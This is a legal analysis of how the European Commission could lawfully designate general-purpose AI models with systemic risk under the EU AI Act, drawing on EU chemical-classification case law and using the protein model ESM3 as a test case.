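Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, lists seven criteria, all of which the Commission "shall take into account" when it decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In *Pfizer*, risk means the likelihood and seriousness of a harm, so a criterion is useful evidence if it shows what harm a model could do or how many people that harm could reach.

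| Criterion | What it measures | Value as evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size | Low; newer small models often outperform older large ones |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Mostly size | Low, unless the data cover a dangerous subject |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | Size | Low to moderate, as a rough sign of capability |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Kind of model | Can point to a particular danger |
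| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Capability | High if the tests involve dangerous tasks |
| (f) Impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | Exposure | Moderate; indicates how far a harm could spread |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Exposure | Moderate, for the same reason |

The first three criteria overlap heavily, because the usual rule of thumb lets anyone who knows two of the figures work out the third. A decision that cited all three as separate grounds would count the model's size more than once.

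Criterion (e) comes closest to the evidence that *Pfizer* requires, but a model can meet it too through tests that have little to do with danger. A model may perform many tasks without extra training and still be useless to a hacker. None of the seven criteria directly measures how likely people are to misuse the model, how much harm they could do, or how much the model adds to what they could already do. The Commission could apply every criterion and still know very little about the probability of harm.

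The Commission could partly repair this by amending the annex, which Article 52(4) lets it do by delegated act, "by specifying and updating the criteria". Adding the results of safety tests, which Vanschoren recommends using alongside capability, could count as specifying criterion (e). Until then, the Commission can still consider such results in individual cases, because the annex does not forbid it and recital 111 gives the criteria only as examples.

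#### The presumption at 10,000 business users

The only presumption on this route concerns reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption does not establish that the model is highly capable or presents a systemic risk, and the Commission must still weigh the other six criteria.

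Ten thousand is a low figure for a market with more than 30 million businesses. The Digital Markets Act uses the same number, but the business users must be active and the company must also have 45 million monthly end users. Annex XIII appears to require only that 10,000 registered businesses could use the model. A business that signed up and never returned would therefore count, and a sole trader would count as much as a large bank.

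In another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) asked which dangers arise only because many people use the same model. They concluded that most involve bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view has little effect on any single user, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion. Other examples are gender stereotypes in creative writing and a drift towards American cultural norms.

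They conclude that risks from reach do not require a model to be among the most capable, and that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". A provider would quote both conclusions. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the risk of spreading bias is hard to describe that way if any reasonably competent chatbot can do it.

The Commission would point to recital 111, which says that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. Röttger and colleagues also consider it legally feasible to take reach into account. But a recital cannot override the wording of an article, so a designation based on reach alone would have a serious legal weakness.

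Designating a model for its reach alone would also be hard to defend as proportionate. Röttger and colleagues examined whether the measures in a late draft of the Code of Practice would reduce the risks from reach. Most were general enough to help, since a provider could test for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities. Others, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft, mainly address the dangers of advanced capabilities. A provider whose model is popular but not especially capable could reasonably question why it must take those measures to address a risk such as bias.

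The figures are hard to obtain. Röttger and colleagues suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model affects millions of people, and counting those who send it more than a minimum number of requests each month. Only the companies that offer access to a model have this information. Downloads, search traffic and press coverage are poor substitutes, and surveys fail because few users know which version of a model they are using. Counting a developer's direct customers may also badly understate reach, because one customer may build an app that a million people use. The Commission would need records from the provider and from other companies that host the model.

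Reach is most useful as supporting evidence. If tests show that a model can help people break into company networks, the number of people who can use it affects how likely an attack is. User numbers can supply the exposure part of a risk assessment, which capability tests leave out.

### The scientific panel's qualified alert

Under Article 90, the scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its investigative powers after informing the board of national representatives that advises on the Act.

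In the European Commission's online edition, Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete identifiable risk as a starting point for designation. An alert that reported only a model's size and benchmark scores would therefore not be enough. Because the panel has to name a danger, its alert comes closer to the *Pfizer* standard than the Annex XIII criteria do.

Even so, an alert is not a scientific risk assessment, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect and may have worked from public documents. If the Commission simply copied the alert into a decision, the provider could argue that the Commission had treated a suspicion as a finding without anyone investigating it.

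#### Designating without an alert

The Commission can designate a model without an alert because it can start the procedure itself. Such a designation may still lack enough expert support, since *Alpharma* excuses the lack of an official opinion only in exceptional circumstances.

The panel is well placed to give an opinion. Article 68 requires its members to have current expertise, be independent of AI providers and declare their interests publicly. It also tasks the panel with advising on the classification of models, so the Commission can ask for advice without waiting for an alert. If the Commission had not asked, a court would want to know why.

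Urgency might be a good justification if a model had just appeared and criminals were already using it. The Commission could also rely on other independent work, such as tests by ENISA or a national AI security institute, if that work covered the same model or at least the same danger. Benchmark scores that AI Office staff had gathered from company websites would be a much weaker substitute.

#### Designating against the panel's view

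Article 52 does not make the panel's opinion binding. If the panel advised against designation, the Commission could still designate the model, but under *Pfizer* it would have to give specific reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The easiest course would be to accept the panel's scientific findings and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the panel found that a model gave trained chemists modest help with a nerve agent, and thought this too little to justify designation. The Commission could accept the finding but decide that modest help is enough.

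The Commission would find the designation much harder to defend if the panel had found no measurable help. It would then need contrary evidence of comparable quality, such as a second set of experiments, and an explanation of why the panel's tests had missed the effect.

The panel may have said nothing about a model only because nobody has looked at it, so its silence does not necessarily mean disagreement. When a provider receives the file, it should therefore ask whether the panel discussed its model and what individual members said. If a minority of experts dissented from an alert, the Commission would do well to answer their objections in its decision.

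### How two scientific classifications failed in court

The EU courts can annul a classification even when experts supported it. In both leading chemicals cases, the European Chemicals Agency's Risk Assessment Committee had backed the Commission, and the Commission lost because of what the committee had left out of its assessment.

#### Coal tar pitch

Coal tar pitch, the solid left over from distilling coal tar, is used mainly to bind electrodes for the aluminium and steel industries. In 2013 the Commission classified it as very toxic to aquatic life, immediately and in the long term. Bilbaína de Alquitranes and 17 other suppliers and users challenged the classification (T-689/13).

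The committee considered tests on the pitch as a whole inconclusive, partly because the laboratories had not used ultraviolet light, which makes some of the ingredients more toxic. It instead used a "summation method", multiplying the concentration of each toxic ingredient by a factor reflecting its toxicity and adding up the results. A total of 25% or more puts the substance in the class. For 16 ingredients of the pitch, the total was 14,521%, or 581 times the limit.

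The method assumes that the ingredients dissolve completely in water. Together they made up 9.2% of the pitch, yet according to the committee's own background document, no more than 0.0014% of the pitch dissolves. That is about 71,000 times less than the assumed 100%. As a rough check, dividing the total by the same factor gives:

14,521% ÷ 71,000 ≈ 0.2%

A correction for solubility could thus take the pitch from far above the limit to far below it.

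The *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2015) annulled the classification. The judges applied the usual light review, but the Commission still had to show that it had considered all the relevant factors (paragraph 24), and it could not show this for the low solubility. The committee had itself written that its assumption was a worst case and would probably overstate the toxicity. The judges saw no need for the expert report that the companies had requested, because they could follow the science without it.

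On appeal, the Commission argued that it had no choice under the method, because the only test was whether the total reached 25% and the rules did not mention the solubility of the whole substance. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017). It held that the rules did not prohibit the Commission from considering other factors, and that the Commission's duty of careful examination required it to consider any relevant factor, including those the method did not mention (paragraphs 39 and 47).

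Like the summation method, Annex XIII tells the Commission what to count. After *Bilbaína*, the Commission could not defend a designation just by saying that it had gone through the list. If the Commission feared that a model would help users work with dangerous viruses, but the provider had removed all virology from the training data, that removal would be as relevant as the solubility of the pitch was in that case.

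The duty can also work against a provider. The Court of Justice observed that applying the method automatically could understate the danger of a substance with few known ingredients (paragraph 46). Similarly, a model might have modest figures on most of the Annex XIII criteria but one alarming ability, which the Commission would be entitled, perhaps obliged, to examine.

#### Titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying it as a presumed cause of cancer when people inhale it. The Risk Assessment Committee supported the milder category of "suspected" cause, which the Commission adopted in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% very small particles.

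The classification rested on a study in which animals that had breathed in the powder developed lung tumours. The companies argued that the animals' lungs had been so overloaded with dust that the result proved little. The committee had used the density of individual particles to calculate how full the lungs were, but titanium dioxide particles tend to clump together, and clumps take up more space for the same mass. In November 2022 the General Court found that the committee had made a manifest error in accepting the study and annulled the classification (T-279/20 and related cases).

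France and the Commission appealed. According to Mondaq, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment, but the Court of Justice upheld it on narrower grounds on 1 August 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review by deciding for itself whether the density figure was appropriate, because that question called for a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

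| | Coal tar pitch | Titanium dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Factor left out | The pitch barely dissolves in water | The particles clump together, which affects how full the lungs were |
| Where the flaw lay | A method applied without checking its main assumption | A key study accepted without examining a reason to doubt it |
| What the judges could decide | Whether the Commission had considered solubility | Whether the committee had considered clumping |
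| What they had to leave to the experts | How toxic the pitch is | Which density is correct |

These cases show a provider how to frame its arguments. Suppose the Commission's testers let a model try each hacking task 50 times and counted a single success as a pass. The court would probably leave the number of attempts to the Commission's judgment, so the provider would do better to argue that the Commission never considered how that number affected the score than to argue that 50 attempts are too many.

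The distinction between omitting a relevant factor and assessing it is not sharp, because judges need some scientific judgment to decide that a factor is relevant. It still matters in practice, because the Commission can avoid an omission, which a court will hold against it, by addressing a difficulty in a reasoned paragraph. The court will usually respect that assessment.

The Commission could overlook more relevant factors when designating a model than when classifying a chemical. Chemical classification concerns hazard, so the Commission need not estimate how many people will be exposed to the substance. The AI Act refers to systemic *risk*, and a court applying *Pfizer* would expect the Commission to consider who can use the model, for what purposes, and what alternatives exist.

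The General Court had also annulled the titanium dioxide classification on the ground that the substance had no "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. A provider might similarly argue that any danger comes from how people deploy its model and is therefore not specific to the model's capabilities. The precedent is weak because the Court of Justice found it unnecessary to examine that part of the judgment.

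### A test case: ESM3

ESM3 is a model of proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out most functions in living cells. It represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this information, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature and to screen thousands of variants on a computer.

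EvolutionaryScale made ESM3 in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest for research, but the larger two are available only through the company's service, which filters requests. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, published in May 2026, argues that applying the Article 55 duties to ESM3 would be desirable because the model could be used in making biological weapons. The paper concedes that the Act does not currently seem to cover ESM3, and proposes designation as the easiest short-term remedy.

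A careful official would begin with the facts, and one of them looks wrong. The paper puts the training compute of the smallest model at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have had to go through its training data about 165 times to reach the published figure. The largest model would have needed two to three passes, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that one. The mistake matters because the paper's argument concentrates on the small model, which a malicious user could run without any filter. If a designation decision contained the same error, the provider could show that the Commission had confused two models with different abilities and safeguards.

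#### Whether ESM3 is general-purpose

Only a general-purpose AI model can be a model with systemic risk. If ESM3 is not general-purpose, the Commission cannot designate it, however dangerous it may be.

ESM3 fails the Commission's working test (paragraph 17), because it does not generate language or turn text into images or video. The small version also falls well short of 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically on "physical systems", which is outside the Act if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. However, a model that fails the working test is still general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (paragraph 20).

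The paper has some textual arguments for an exception. Under recital 98, models that have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision should be considered to display significant generality. ESM3 has at least 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also names "biological sequences" as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which would be odd if lawmakers had thought only models of human language could qualify.

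The argument from the annex is weaker than it looks, because the criteria apply to models that are already general-purpose, and some of those can read DNA sequences as well as ordinary text. The annex's mention of biological sequences therefore has a purpose even if no specialised biological model ever qualifies. The parameter count in recital 98 cannot settle whether a model's tasks are distinct. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design a new protein. A biologist would call these different tasks, but a lawyer for the provider would call them variations on the single task of completing a protein's description.

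Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, offer a more systematic way to decide. Their study for the Joint Research Centre first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions need not be in words, and a few worked examples in another form would do. The remaining models then face tests in four areas of ability:

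- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The tests must suit the kind of data the model handles, so failing ESM3 for not answering questions in English would be unfair. The definition of comprehension also covers meaning in forms other than natural language, which might include proteins. But ESM3 would probably struggle at the first stage, because every prompt it accepts is a request about a protein. Even if it passed, it is hard to see how it could demonstrate reasoning about probabilities or hypothetical situations by producing amino acids. Burden and colleagues note that a model with a very restricted output may be unable to show competence in any area.

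Their framework could not settle by itself whether ESM3 is general-purpose. They illustrate it only with language models and set no pass mark. They describe an average score of about 4.0 as the level that captures models people intuitively regard as general-purpose. But in their own results OpenAI's GPT-4o averages 3.90 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, so a strict cut-off at 4.0 would exclude two models widely regarded as general-purpose. A lower pass mark would not make ESM3 qualify, because it falls short on the range of its tasks, not on how well it performs them.

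A court would therefore probably annul a designation of ESM3 without considering the evidence on risk. The Commission could first revise its guidelines, as the paper suggests, to cover models that are general within one scientific field. A designation would then no longer contradict the guidelines, but it would still have to meet the definition in Article 3(63), which only the EU courts can interpret authoritatively. The paper's more secure remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The paper also mentions the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which do not currently list biological AI models.

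#### The evidence of risk

Even if a court accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, the paper's evidence would be too weak for a lawful decision. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and rates ESM3 as able to make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. The researchers based these ratings on the developer's documentation and describe them as subjective. Nobody tested whether a person with ESM3 gets further than a person without it.

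The paper's underlying logic is reasonable. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each one:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5 × p6 × p7

If a tool doubled the chance of success at four steps and left the others unchanged, it would make an attack 16 (2^4) times as likely. A starting chance of one in a billion would rise to about one in 60 million, and a starting chance of one in 10,000 would rise to one in 625. The Commission might tolerate the first risk but not the second. The paper estimates neither the starting chance nor the size of the increase, so it describes a hazard without measuring the risk.

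A lawful decision would need much more than this. The most valuable addition would be an experiment in which trained biologists try to design harmless proteins with chosen properties, some using ESM3 and others using older tools. Other protein models, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, are also widely available, so without this comparison the Commission could not say what ESM3 adds or explain why it had designated ESM3 but not similar models.

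The Commission would also have to address evidence that favours the provider. EvolutionaryScale has said that it removed both viral sequences and listed toxins from the small model's training data. This limits what the model can do, so it is more than a safeguard, and a court following *Bilbaína* would expect the Commission to find out by how much. The paper also cites researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real danger, and it acknowledges that obtaining materials, using a laboratory and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles. A decision that left out this evidence would have the same kind of gap as the titanium dioxide classification.

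Finally, designation would have to achieve something. People have already downloaded the small model, and imposing duties on the provider would not retrieve those copies. Testing and incident reports could still inform decisions about later versions, and the duties would have more effect on the two larger models, which the provider controls. This favours designating the larger models, but their filters make them less useful to an attacker. Overall, a designation of ESM3 under the present rules has perhaps a one in ten chance of surviving a challenge.

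### A file that could survive review

The Commission would have a much better case against a language model, for example one released in 2027 that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the threshold, and matched the leading models at finding ways into protected computer networks. Such a model would plainly be general-purpose, and the danger is among the best documented. The file behind its designation should contain the following.

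1. *The model and the legal basis.* The file identifies the exact version, how people can get access to it, and why it is general-purpose. It goes through all seven Annex XIII criteria, with the source and margin of error for each figure, and explains which ones carried weight. User numbers come from the provider and from other companies that host the model.

2. *A risk assessment.* It names the harm, for example attacks that shut down hospitals in several member states, and follows the chain from the model's abilities to that result. Testers compare the model with the leading models and with older ones that anyone can obtain, and record how many attempts and which tools they allowed. For each link that nobody can test safely, the assessment explains what indirect evidence exists and how uncertain it is. It then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, if only within broad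 ranges.

3. *Independent expert advice.* The Commission asks the scientific panel for a written opinion on the assessment, even if an alert from the panel started the procedure. The experts declare their interests and record any dissent. If the Commission disagrees with them, it gives reasons of comparable scientific quality.

4. *Answers to contrary evidence.* This part deals with the best studies and arguments against designation, including any that no Annex XIII criterion mentions. If the model does well against simulated networks but fails against well-defended ones, the file must acknowledge the failure and explain why the risk remains.

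5. *A real hearing.* The provider sees a draft decision and the Commission's file, as it would after submitting rebuttal arguments. It receives the test results early enough to repeat them, and the Commission runs its own tests again if the provider finds a plausible error.

6. *Proportionality.* The Commission cannot select only the cheaper Article 55 duties, but it can compare designation with milder courses, such as asking the provider to sign the Code of Practice voluntarily or waiting for better tests. It estimates the costs and benefits of each, including the cost of doing nothing. It also sets a date for reviewing the designation itself, instead of waiting for the provider to request a reassessment.

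7. *The reasons.* The decision explains in plain terms what the Commission found, what it could not establish, and why it considers the remaining risk unacceptable. It relies on facts as they stood on the day of adoption, so someone must check for new versions of the model and new research shortly before the Commission adopts it.

Preparing such a file would take months and a good share of the AI Office's small staff, and the model might change in the meantime. The Commission will be tempted to save time by relying on public benchmarks and user numbers. The chance that a court would annul a designation made that way is perhaps two in three. With a complete file, that chance would fall to about one in six.
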